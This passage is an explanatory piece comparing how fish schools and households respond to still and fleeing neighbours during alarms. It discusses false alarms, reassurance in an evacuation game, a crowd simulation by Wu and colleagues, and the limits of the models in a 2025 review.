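People and fish both respond to still neighbours as well as active ones. The fish studies show that responding to still neighbours can be useful when false alarms are common and the neighbours are watching for danger themselves. They also suggest that a group can change how far alarms spread by changing who sees whom, even if no member becomes more or less responsive. In a building, the layout of rooms and windows affects who sees whom, much as spacing does in a school of fish.

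But fish have no broadcast to tell the whole school that a predator is near or that an alarm was false. They also cannot explain why they fled or press a "Safe" button, so they cannot spread reassurance as players did in the evacuation game. A still fish may mislead its neighbours, but it does not claim to know anything. And a fish has no reason to be embarrassed about moving first.

Wu and colleagues suggest that sudden changes of direction could spread through an evacuating crowd and cause collisions or a stampede, and that better guidance could prevent this. Their simulation contains no people, exits or announcements, so it does not test this hypothesis. Cailin O'Connor, a misinformation researcher who was not involved in the 2025 review, told The New York Times that its models were too simple to capture the complex effects of misinformation.

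Reef fish also have far more experience with alarms than people do. A reef fish sees a false alarm every few minutes and can quickly adjust its response, and over many generations predators have removed the fish that respond badly. A household may face only one or two evacuations in a lifetime, so it has little chance to learn how reliably its neighbours' staying put means there is no danger.
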